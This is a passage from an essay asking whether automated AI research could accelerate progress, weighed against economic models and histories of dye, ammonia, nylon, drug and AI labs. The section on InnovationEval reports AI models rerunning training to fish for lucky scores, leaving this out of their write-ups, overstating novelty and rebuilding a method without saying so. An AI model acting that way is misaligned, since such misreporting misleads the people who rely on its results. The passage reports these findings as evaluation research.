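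Jones and Tonetti cite computers as evidence that the elasticity is low. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. With an elasticity below 1, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income, and the scarce inputs earn a larger one. So a historian can also look for the input whose share of spending rises as the others get cheaper. This sign can be misleading, though. In Whitfill and Wu's results, computing's growing share of research budgets supported opposite conclusions depending on whether they counted computing power or experiments.

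Jones and Tonetti project two paths for American growth. If AI follows past patterns of automation, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In both cases automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth can't explode until machines take over the last tasks that hold it back.

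The exact numbers are uncertain. The January draft by Jones and Tonetti had output 19% above its old trend by 2060 on the slower path, and the March version has 13%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from May, puts growth on the fast path at 13% in 2040 instead of nearly 10%. The projections also depend on how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT.

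One reply is that the set of hard tasks shrinks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. The blogger expects robots to match people at general labour by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer among the weak links. The point about dates is fair, but the claim about the elasticity is too strong. The blogger expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain, and the elasticity would determine how much those limit growth.

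*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the reply to AI research. In its model, the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero, so research effort always has a ceiling, and the question is how fast that ceiling rises. With the paper's elasticity of 0.61, each halving of the share raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

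Acceleration can sustain itself only if both the ceiling and the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply rise fast enough. Tadepalli measures how many times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and both numbers must exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 for the ceiling (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for AI labour (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, progress accelerated 49% of the time, and AI labour was the tighter limit in 80% of cases.

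If that is right, tasks that are hard to automate hold research back less than the limit on how many AI researchers the chips can run. But the 3.45 comes from METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete, ranked by how long they take people, and the longest tasks are not always the hardest to automate. Deciding which experiment to run may take an expert ten minutes and still be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues note that there are no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

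Tadepalli also counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers and leaves out what their experiments need. Even if AI could do every task that people now do, those experiments would still have to run on the same chips. If research depends on frontier-size experiments, the chance of acceleration with a fixed stock of chips is probably lower than 49%.

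## Experiments and scale-up in dyes, ammonia and drugs

Automated researchers could run many more experiments than people do, if they had enough chips. How much that would help depends on the experiments. Researchers test in a flask or on a small model when the real thing would take too long or cost too much to try, and some of these tests predict the real result much better than others. Even a discovery that passes a good test may fail at full scale. For several of the old labs' best-known discoveries, we know roughly how many trials the researchers ran, how well the test predicted success, and what delayed the work next.

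### Dyes

Early dye chemists worked largely by trial and error. *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (Murmann, 2003) describes how they treated aniline, an oily liquid from coal tar, with one chemical after another, with little idea why some of the products could colour cloth. August Kekulé's 1865 theory of the benzene ring took more than a decade to have much effect on the search for dyes.

By then chemists had an enormous number of azo dyes to search through. A chemist makes an azo dye in two steps, by treating an amine (a compound related to ammonia) with nitrous acid and then joining the product to a second compound. A hundred amines and a hundred second compounds would give 10,000 dyes, even without a third component. Hagan and Poulin (2021), in *Statistics of the early synthetic dye industry*, dated the dyes in the first edition (1924) of the *Colour Index*, the trade's catalogue.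 New dyes appeared fastest around 1889, and azo dyes dominated that peak. The rate later fell, even though the German firms kept hiring chemists. This suggests that research productivity fell, but a count of dyes can't show whether the later ones were better.

Bayer employed 54 chemists in 1889, according to *The Bayer Story* (Verg, Plumpe and Schultheis, 1988). Its new main laboratory had a room for pilot-plant experiments, which test a process at a scale between the bench and the factory. In *The Emergence of the German Dye Industry* (1959), John Beer reports that Bayer made and tested nearly 2,400 colours in 1896 and put 37 of them on the market, or about one in 64. Homburg thinks Beer and some other historians dated industrial research too early, but that criticism doesn't affect these counts.

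The firms tested new dyes in their own dye-houses, which *German Industry and Global Enterprise* (Abelshauser, von Hippel and colleagues, 2004) calls "testing stations". Workers dyed samples of cloth, washed them and left them in the light. This was a good test because it closely matched how customers would use the cloth, so a dye that faded on a windowsill would also fade in a customer's curtains.

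But passing the test did not guarantee sales. Hagan and Poulin count more than 1,200 synthetic colourants that firms introduced between 1856 and 1924, and find that American firms imported or made fewer than a quarter of them in significant amounts. Some were too expensive, some faded and some were poisonous. The trade figures begin in 1913, so they leave out dyes that had sold well until something better replaced them, such as aldehyde green, a success of the 1860s. Buyers' standards also changed. In 1861 dyers refused a new violet because it faded, but by 1867 the public accepted fading colours if they were bright enough.

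Firms found bright colours much sooner than lasting ones. Malachite green came out in 1878, but dyers had to wait until 1920 for a jade green that survived sunlight and washing. The new dye belonged to a different chemical family, so firms would probably not have found it by testing more dyes related to malachite green.

With indigo, the main obstacle was cost. The chemist Adolf von Baeyer worked out how to make it in the laboratory, and BASF, one of Bayer's main rivals, bought the rights in 1880. Meile der Innovationen's *BASF*, a popular history, says the company began selling a version the next year but gave up after three years because the process was too expensive. Full-scale production did not begin until 1897, when BASF had a route that started from naphthalene, a cheap part of coal tar. By the usual account, one important step in that route came from an accident, when a thermometer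 broke and its mercury sped up the reaction.

Work in the factory could matter as much as the original discovery. Murmann notes that the price of alizarin, a red dye, fell from 270 marks around 1870 to 9 marks in 1886. Better methods of large-scale production contributed to the fall, along with cheaper raw materials and fierce competition. To produce the first synthetic dye, a purple, its inventor William Perkin had to learn how to make aniline in iron vessels instead of glass ones.

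### Ammonia

In July 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed BASF a tabletop apparatus that made ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen. Ammonia was valuable because manufacturers could turn it into fertiliser and explosives. To combine at a useful speed, the two gases need high pressure and a hot catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Haber's best catalysts were osmium, which was extremely rare, and uranium, which traces of air and water easily spoiled.

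Alwin Mittasch led BASF's search for a better catalyst. His colleague Georg Stern designed a small high-pressure reactor with a removable cartridge that held about two grams of catalyst, so that an assistant could change samples quickly. BASF ran two or three dozen of these reactors side by side. By early 1912 the group had carried out about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 catalysts. The total had reached about 20,000 tests when the search ended a decade later.

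The test was excellent because it ran the same reaction as the factory, under similar conditions, and measured the result that mattered, the amount of ammonia produced. Pure iron had performed poorly, so it was a surprise when a sample of Swedish iron ore worked very well in November 1909. Mittasch suspected that impurities in the ore were helping, and his group began adding other substances to iron. Within months they had a good mixture of iron and aluminium oxide, to which they later added potassium and calcium. Ammonia plants still mostly use descendants of this catalyst, so the thousands of later tests led to refinements but nothing radically better.

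Carl Bosch, who was in charge of building the plant, then faced a problem that no catalyst test could have solved. In his 1932 Nobel lecture, he recalled that BASF put its first two larger reactors inside reinforced concrete in case they exploded, and that both burst after about 80 hours. He added that if they had contained osmium, the world's supply of the metal, which BASF had bought up, would have been lost.

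Bosch examined the broken steel under a microscope. Hot hydrogen had entered the walls and reacted with the carbon that gives steel much of its strength, leaving the metal brittle. Thicker walls would only have delayed the failure. In 1911 Bosch solved the problem by splitting the wall's two functions between two layers. An inner tube of soft iron, with almost no carbon for the hydrogen to react with, kept the gas in. An outer jacket of strong steel withstood the pressure, and small holes in the jacket let out hydrogen that leaked through the lining before it could damage the steel.

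BASF also had to build compressors that could run for months without stopping, and to produce very pure hydrogen cheaply, because small amounts of sulphur or carbon monoxide spoiled the catalyst. The first plant opened at Oppau in September 1913. Mittasch had a usable catalyst by early 1910, so more than three of the four years between Haber's demonstration and the first factory came after the main discovery. Running a thousand times as many catalyst tests might therefore have saved only a few months.

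### Nylon

Nylon moved from laboratory to factory in a similar way, though Wallace Carothers's group at Du Pont synthesised far fewer candidates than Mittasch tested. In 1930 one of Carothers's chemists, Julian Hill, found that he could pull a molten polyester into a strong, silky fibre. A simple test ruled it out because it melted at too low a temperature to survive washing and ironing. The result was correct for this polyester but a poor guide to others. In 1941 two British chemists used different ingredients to make a polyester that melted at a much higher temperature, and Du Pont later sold it as Dacron.

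In 1935 Elmer Bolton, who ran Du Pont's chemical research, chose nylon over another polymer that Carothers preferred, because both of nylon's ingredients could be made from cheap benzene. But one of the ingredients was made only in laboratories, so Du Pont had to invent a way to produce it in bulk. Nylon also melts at about 260 °C, close to the temperature where it starts to break down. Engineers had to design pumps that could force the hot liquid through tiny holes without bubbles, and then work out how to stop finished stockings from losing their shape.

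The first full-size plant, at Seaford in Delaware, cost about $8 million. If Carothers had about ten chemists for seven years, and each cost Du Pont $10,000 a year in salary, help and supplies, the original research cost about $700,000. Even if that estimate is off by a factor of two, the plant cost several times as much as the research, and this leaves out the cost of nearly five years of development. Not all of the $8 million went to solving problems, since Du Pont would have needed a factory even if it had known exactly how to build one. Still, the comparison shows why faster laboratory work would have brought nylon to market only a little sooner.

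### Compound 606 and Prontosil

The test itself was the obstacle for Paul Ehrlich, who ran a research institute in Frankfurt. The institute made arsenic compounds and tried them on infected animals, hoping to find one that killed the parasite without killing the patient. His chemist Alfred Bertheim made compound 606 in 1907. An assistant tested it, mainly against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and the institute set it aside.

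In 1909 Sahachiro Hata joined the institute from Japan, where he had learned to infect rabbits with syphilis. Ehrlich asked him to retest the old compounds, and he found that 606 cured the rabbits. The chemical firm Hoechst began selling it as Salvarsan in 1910, after giving doctors about 65,000 free doses. Historians disagree about whether the first assistant had been careless or had tested 606 on the wrong disease. Either way, the institute had the drug for two years without knowing that it worked. With more chemists, the institute would have made more compounds but still rejected them using the same test.

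Salvarsan's number, 606, may mean the sixth compound of the sixth series, though it is often taken as a count of failures. Outside the laboratory, the drug was hard to use because it spoiled in air and doctors had to dissolve it carefully just before injecting it. In 1912 Ehrlich brought out compound 914, which was easier to use but somewhat less effective.

The discovery of Prontosil, the first widely used drug against bacterial infections, depended even more on the choice of test. Two Bayer chemists had made the compound, an azo dye, and in 1932 their colleague Gerhard Domagk found that it saved mice from a lethal dose of streptococci. It did nothing to the bacteria in a test tube. Researchers in Paris later worked out that the body splits the dye and that one of the fragments is the actual drug. A company that had screened compounds only in test tubes, which is faster and cheaper than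 using mice, would have rejected Prontosil.

### Drug screening since the 1980s

Drug companies later automated both halves of Ehrlich's search, making compounds and testing them, so their experience is the closest thing we have to a trial of automated research. Scannell and colleagues review it in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012). Combinatorial chemistry builds molecules from standard parts in every possible combination. During the 1980s and 1990s, it raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year about 800-fold. In high-throughput screening, robots test whole libraries of compounds against a chosen protein. From the mid-1990s, this cut the cost of testing about tenfold.

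Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, falling roughly 80-fold in total. Scannell and colleagues call this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline began long before the robots arrived, so automation did not cause it. But automation did not visibly slow it either, and the share of drugs that passed clinical trials stayed about the same.

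Scannell and colleagues give several explanations for the decline that are unrelated to laboratory tests. A new drug has to be better than the old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. Regulators have become more cautious, and companies spent freely when profits were high. Without automation the decline might have been steeper. But they also suspect that the industry overrated its new methods. Older researchers had often tried compounds on animals or living tissue, where a drug has to get through the body and do something useful. A robot usually measures whether a molecule sticks to one protein. If that protein turns out not to matter much in the disease, even the best-fitting molecule in the library won't be a useful treatment.

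There is some evidence for this view. Swinney and Anthony, in *How Were New Medicines Discovered?* (2011), studied drugs that worked in a new way and won American approval between 1999 and 2008. Researchers found 28 of them by looking for a useful effect in cells or animals and only 17 by starting from a target protein, although the industry favoured the second method at the time. Nobody knows how much companies spent on each approach, so we can't tell from these numbers which was more efficient.

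In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues report that new drugs per dollar began to rise around 2010. They mainly credit better information about which targets matter in a disease, much of it from human genetics, along with a shift towards rare diseases and more flexible regulators. Minikel and colleagues (2024) find that drug programmes backed by genetic evidence are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical trials as those without it. So the industry seems to have done better once it improved its guesses about what would work in patients.

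### A better test or more tests

Scannell and Bosley quantified this trade-off in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They measure a test's quality by its correlation with the final outcome, where 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly and 0 means it is useless. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as running 10 or even 100 times as many tests.

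A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose the true quality of candidates follows a bell curve, and a researcher tests *N* of them and picks the one with the highest score. On average, the true quality of that candidate is

correlation × (expected highest score among *N* candidates)

with both quality and scores measured in standard deviations above the average. The expected highest score grows very slowly. It is about 3.2 with a thousand candidates, 3.9 with ten thousand and 4.9 with a million. Multiplying by the correlation gives the quality of the winner:

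| Correlation of the test with the outcome | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

When test results have a correlation of 0.5 with real performance, running ten times as many tests helps about as much as raising the correlation to 0.6. A thousand tests at 0.5 find a slightly better candidate than a million at 0.3. With a weak test, the larger the batch, the more likely the top scorer is to be a candidate that suits the quirks of the test. Mittasch's search was productive because his reactors predicted factory yields so well, and he could have got most of the benefit from far fewer trials.

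This arithmetic understates the value of extra tests in two situations. The first is when a few candidates are far better than a bell curve would predict, because a larger search is more likely to include one of them. The second is when the researcher can combine many results instead of picking a single winner. A drug company can't combine a hundred mediocre compounds into one good drug, but an AI developer can put many small improvements into the same model. If the improvements simply added up, ten times as many tests of equal quality could bring close to ten times the progress.

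### Small and large training runs

In AI research, small experiments are the trials and benchmarks are usually the test. The scale-up is the large training run, which may cost too much to repeat if it goes wrong. Automated researchers would mostly increase the number of trials. That would help a lot if small runs predict large ones as well as Mittasch's reactors predicted the factory. It would help much less if small runs are more like protein screens, which often fail to predict whether a drug will work in patients.

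Researchers have to predict both whether a change that helps a small model will help a large one and whether a better benchmark score means that the model is more useful, including for further research. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks, as METR thinks some may do, scores become a worse guide to usefulness, even when researchers predict perfectly which changes will help a large model.

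Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined the first prediction in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which inventions were responsible. They took a small model with a modern design, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy.

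Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer used in today's language models, made the small model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. This overlap also gives less reason to expect that an AI developer can keep accumulating small gains indefinitely. Adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which was still nearly 300 times too small.

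Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. They extended this trend to estimate that, at the size of a typical notable model's training run in 2023, an early transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

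The other improvement that grew with scale corrected an earlier mistake. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers spend most of any extra computation on a bigger model rather than on more training data. Their experiments had used models that were too small, among other problems. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the model and the data should grow at the same rate. The two recipes work about equally well at the sizes OpenAI had tested, so comparing them at those sizes would not have exposed the error. By 2023 the gain from the better recipe had reached a factor of 3.7.

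Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. They conclude that limits on computing power could slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use, since an idea that will be very valuable in a large model may look ordinary in a small one. Some ideas might even make small models worse and large ones better.

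### How well small runs extrapolate

The same study also provides much of the evidence that small experiments are useful. Apart from the transformer, nearly everything it tested helped about as much in small models as in large ones. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 got better with size at almost the same rate as one with them. A small experiment therefore gives a nearly correct estimate of how much changes like these would help a large model.

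The transformer's advantage was also visible at small scale. In these experiments it was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in the easiest comparison, a gap no sensible researcher would overlook. Gundlach and colleagues also found that this advantage grows with scale, using only models with fewer than 30 million parameters, by training several sizes and looking at the trend. An automated researcher could do the same. This would take more compute per idea than testing at a single small size, but still far less than a full-size run.

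The trend itself is uncertain, though. The 352-fold figure comes from extending a line to training runs probably more than ten thousand times as large as any in the study, and a small error in the line's slope would change the figure a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and have put much less work into large LSTMs. With better settings, LSTMs might not fall so far behind.

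AI developers have made successful predictions across similar increases in scale. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI says it used models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text. It also forecast GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But it warned that some abilities remained hard to forecast. Predicting how a chosen training recipe will perform at a larger scale is also easier than finding out which of a thousand new ideas will improve it.

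Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models and estimates the computation used to develop each one. About half would have been possible even under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2. This suggests many useful ideas don't need frontier-sized experiments. But this share counts every innovation equally, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, one or two can matter more than all the rest.

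Small runs can also miss problems unrelated to efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the changes they tested, including one that keeps the numbers inside a model within a reasonable range, save only a little computation but make training much more reliable. Reliability is easy to undervalue when testing small models because a failed run costs almost nothing. But without it, a training run that occupies thousands of chips for months may not produce a finished model, much as the ammonia plant could not have been built without Bosch's steel.

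On this evidence, AI research looks more like the search for an ammonia catalyst than like drug screening, at least for the first of the two predictions. Small training runs test most changes well, and a developer learns within months whether the test was right, whereas a drug company may wait ten years. More trials should therefore bring real gains. But the changes that small runs test poorly seem to include the most valuable inventions. Finding those may take experiments at several sizes, which leaves fewer chips for everything else.

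The results also affect estimates of what AI could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Those estimates mostly rely on past growth in algorithmic efficiency, which came while developers' training runs were growing every year. Cunningham and colleagues count this dependence on growing computation among the reasons to doubt a self-sustaining acceleration. For training runs that stayed very small, Gundlach and colleagues estimate an efficiency gain of only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have given. A company with a large but fixed stock of chips would be better placed, because it could use an invention as good as the transformer at full scale on the day it found one. But it would lose the automatic gains from using the same invention in ever larger runs, so it would need new inventions more often to keep the same pace.

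## Choosing problems, dividing work and judging results

When computing power is scarce, someone has to decide which experiments get it. Early industrial labs had to allocate chemists and bench space in the same way. Their managers chose problems, divided the work among specialists, and judged whether a result was worth developing. If AI systems could run experiments but not make these decisions, people would still have to make them, and research could go no faster than they could decide.

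### Bayer

Carl Duisberg, a chemist who joined Bayer in the 1880s and later ran the company, did much to organise its research. The historian Georg Meyer-Thurow published a study of Bayer, "The Industrialization of Invention", in 1982.

Many of the problems came from the chemistry, since varying the components of an azo dye took skill but little imagination. Others came from the factory. In the 1880s Bayer had a large stock of para-nitrophenol, an unwanted by-product of dye making, and Duisberg asked the chemist Oskar Hinsberg to find a use for it. Hinsberg turned it into phenacetin, a drug for fever and pain. Bayer began selling it in 1888, and it helped bring the company into medicines.

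Baron's *The Chemical Industry on the Continent* (1909) describes a tour of Bayer's new site at Leverkusen, where the research laboratories looked much like those of a British university. A new chemist earned about £100 in his first year. If he proved useful, he usually got a contract for several years, and he received royalties on products that used his inventions. The large German dye firms kept each chemist strictly in his own department so that he could not carry other people's secrets to a competitor. This must also have made it harder for him to learn about other departments' problems.

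Bayer's staff met every day to discuss what new processes and inventions were worth to the firm. Dye-house tests could show whether a colour would last, but not whether anyone would want it. Bayer had already made at least one expensive mistake of this kind. In the early 1880s its chemist Paul Böttiger found Congo red, which dyed cotton without the usual preparatory treatment. By the usual account Bayer was not interested, so Böttiger patented the dye himself and sold it to AGFA, which made a great success of it.

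Daily meetings did not necessarily prevent such mistakes. Arthur Eichengrün, another Bayer chemist, wrote that the company's head of pharmacology had rejected aspirin in the 1890s because he thought it would harm the heart. In this account, Bayer reconsidered only after doctors had quietly tried the drug on patients. Eichengrün published the story half a century later, and historians disagree about how much of it to believe.

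### Menlo Park and General Electric

Edison chose nearly all the work at Menlo Park. Gilliam, in *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*, describes the laboratory as a way for Edison to multiply himself. Most of his employees had no advanced scientific training, and they carried out experiments he picked. He also decided how the problems fitted together. A light bulb was no use without generators, underground cables and a power station, so his team built a one-third-scale model of the planned Manhattan network in the laboratory's grounds. Edison rejected more than 6,000 specimens of plant fibre and other materials for the filament.

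Edison had far more ideas than he could test alone, so at first every assistant helped. Then his own attention became the limit, because doubling the number of assistants would not have given him twice as much time to direct them. When he grew tired of a subject, the staff and equipment moved on with him, and Gilliam thinks the laboratory would probably have come to a halt without him.

General Electric's laboratory ran many unrelated projects at once, all meant to improve the company's products or factories. Its first director, Willis Whitney, chose some of the problems himself. He had made a profitable lamp filament from carbon treated to behave more like metal, so it seemed reasonable that real metal would do better. He recruited William Coolidge to try making a metal filament because Coolidge was good at working metals. Coolidge succeeded with tungsten, and within five years 85% of lamps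 used it.

Whitney treated Irving Langmuir differently. On his first day, Langmuir was told to walk around and ask the applied researchers what they were working on. He could then study anything he liked, as long as it bore directly on one of their problems. Gilliam calls this a "long leash within a narrow fence". Langmuir had little interest in lamps themselves, but he was curious about how gases behave near very hot metal, and the blackening of bulbs gave him a reason to study this for three years.

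Nitrogen in the bulb slowed the evaporation of tungsten about a hundredfold, but made the lamp so much less efficient that the old design was cheaper to run. A manager who wanted quick results might have stopped the work there. Langmuir made up the loss with a thicker, coiled filament, and the finished lamp needed half a watt per candle, compared with one watt for Coolidge's.

Langmuir's case shows that this kind of freedom can work, but we can't infer from it how often it does. He was an unusually good scientist, and few histories describe researchers who had three free years and produced nothing. Whitney also limited the risk by choosing the area and letting Langmuir choose the question.

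Bell Labs later had systems engineers whose job was to choose the problems that most needed solving and bring them to researchers. These engineers knew the science, the factories and the telephone company's costs. Gilliam argues that anyone familiar with a system can find a good problem in it, but that the best problem might be worth ten times as much.

### Kodak and Du Pont

Kenneth Mees, who directed Kodak's research laboratory from its founding in 1912, doubted that managers could choose research problems well. In a much-quoted remark, he said the best judge of what research to do was the researcher, followed by the head of the department. He thought the research director was probably wrong more than half the time, a committee was wrong most of the time, and a committee of vice presidents was always wrong.

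Leopold Mannes and Leopold Godowsky, who invented Kodak's best-known colour film, Kodachrome, were professional musicians who had experimented with colour photography since their school days. Mees supplied them with materials for years and hired them in 1930. A fixed rule would probably not have recommended this choice, since Kodak already had trained researchers working on colour. The company began selling Kodachrome in 1935.

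Du Pont tried several policies. In 1921 it moved most research into its product departments, whose managers gave researchers practical problems to solve. In 1927 its chemical director, Charles Stine, won money for fundamental research with no product in view, and used some of it to hire Wallace Carothers. Elmer Bolton, who replaced Stine in 1930, wanted research to be profitable, and in 1934 he encouraged Carothers to return to fibres after the group had largely given them up. Because the fibre research then led to nylon, supporters of either man's policy can cite nylon as evidence.

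After the war, Du Pont's managers spent heavily on fundamental research, but it did not produce another product as successful as nylon. In the 1960s they put more effort into launching new businesses. One of these, an artificial shoe leather called Corfam, lost about $100 million before Du Pont gave it up in 1971.

If a rule for choosing problems had produced nylon, Du Pont was better placed than anyone to use it again, yet it failed to repeat that success. Its chemists may have already found the easiest and most valuable polymers, which no choice of problem could change. But this explanation also counts against making the choice routine, because a policy that works in a young field may stop working as the field matures, and managers have to notice when that happens.

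### Whether management held the old labs back

Much of the testimony that management mattered comes from managers, who could be expected to think so. We can check it against what happened when firms copied one another. By 1909 an outsider such as Baron could tour Leverkusen and publish details of its salaries, contracts and meetings. Thousands of firms set up laboratories, yet research productivity fell over the long run, and American firms with labs seem to have got slightly less from their research spending than firms without them. This suggests that a lack of such organisation was not the main thing holding research back.

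The case studies in *The Impact of Industrial Research Labs on Firms’ R&D Productivity* do suggest that one management failure mattered, which was leaving a lab cut off from the rest of its firm. But they include only three such labs, and the failure might have come first, with the rest of the firm no longer listening to a lab that was already doing badly.

Judgement about which problems to work on was much harder to copy than a system of contracts, and a mistake could lose a company a whole product, as happened with Congo red. But better judgement would not always have made research faster. BASF chose the right problem in ammonia and still needed four years to build a plant. I think management limited the value of what the old laboratories found more than it limited their speed. Menlo Park was an exception, because all the work there had to wait for one man's attention.

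### An AI system that chooses experiments well

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing problems and experiments, and often at interpreting the results. *TasteVal* measures the part that comes after someone has set the problem. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and adapting existing models, each scored numerically. The model under test only decides what to try next, and another agent does the coding.

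Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. Efficiency was measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 counts as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

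Each task had only about three experts, so the baseline is the best of a few capable people, not the best in the field. The experts also had to design experiments and interpret results without AI help, which few researchers now do. The interval is so wide because the advantage varied enormously from task to task.

The tasks also had quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. The experts had not faced this harder version, so the model might have matched them under the same conditions. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

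The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So models have recently improved much more at reaching an expert's result quickly than at surpassing it.

### Inventing a new method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a much less flattering result from Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training. The target was a recent method, invented by humans, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. It was published too late for either model to have seen it.

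GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, or 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. That improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method look useful by chance. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were.

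Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments, even though the method works. This is the opposite mistake from keeping an approach because of a lucky run.

### Why both results can be right

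InnovationEval was designed to reward something new, but a model could beat the experts on *TasteVal* without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final answers that models submitted on *TasteVal*, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' answers didn't either. Of those, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of the parts.

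The human standards differ too. InnovationEval compares AI systems with a method that had already succeeded. Most research projects don't produce a method that good, and an ordinary researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might also have achieved little. So models that scored 15% did not match a human success, but they may have done no worse than a typical human attempt.

Opus 5.5 is also newer than the two models that were not given the method. Fable 5.1, which is more closely related to those two, scored 1.68 on the seven *TasteVal* tasks it did not refuse, with an interval of 0.76 to 3.81, so it was not clearly better than the experts.

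The two tests gave consistent results on the treatment of chance. In *TasteVal*, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated it, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It could still score well because the final score came from data it had never seen, so a lucky result during the search did not count. A company developing a new method would have to set up a check like this itself.

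Better choice of experiments could strengthen the feedback loop in AI research, even without invention. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's effect on research is too small for self-sustaining acceleration, but their estimate left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now makes experimental compute go about 15% further. If AI ran all the research and the trend in Jaffe and Sherburn's small tasks also held at the frontier, this gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration across most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

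If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would be strong enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest that human researchers' share is still roughly a third, so this calculation mostly applies to a laboratory that does not exist yet.

### How much of AI research is routine

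Clark thinks that AI cannot yet produce radical new ideas, but that a system able to do the routine work of AI research could still push the field forward, though more slowly. In his account, researchers take a working system, make some part of it larger, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and repeat. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer, are rare.

Clark has good evidence that AI can do routine work. One of Anthropic's regular tests asks a model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. AI agents did less well than humans on another test, which asks them to train small models to perform better on benchmarks. The best agents scored 25–28% in Clark's figures,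 while the versions trained by human developers scored 51%.

Clark is probably right about how researchers spend their time, but the time spent on a kind of work is a poor measure of how much it contributed to the gains. In the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, the gains from everything except the switch to transformers multiply to less than tenfold over eleven years. Even if they greatly overestimated the gain from transformers, that one invention would still account for a large share of the total.

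Some of that history supports Clark, though. The next most important change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, came from the kind of careful measurement he describes. And the transformer reused attention, which machine translation researchers had introduced three years earlier. In *TasteVal*'s classification, the transformer might count as a modification of known parts rather than an invention. If so, a system that combines and modifies ideas well could eventually find something as valuable, provided it recognised the value of what it had found.

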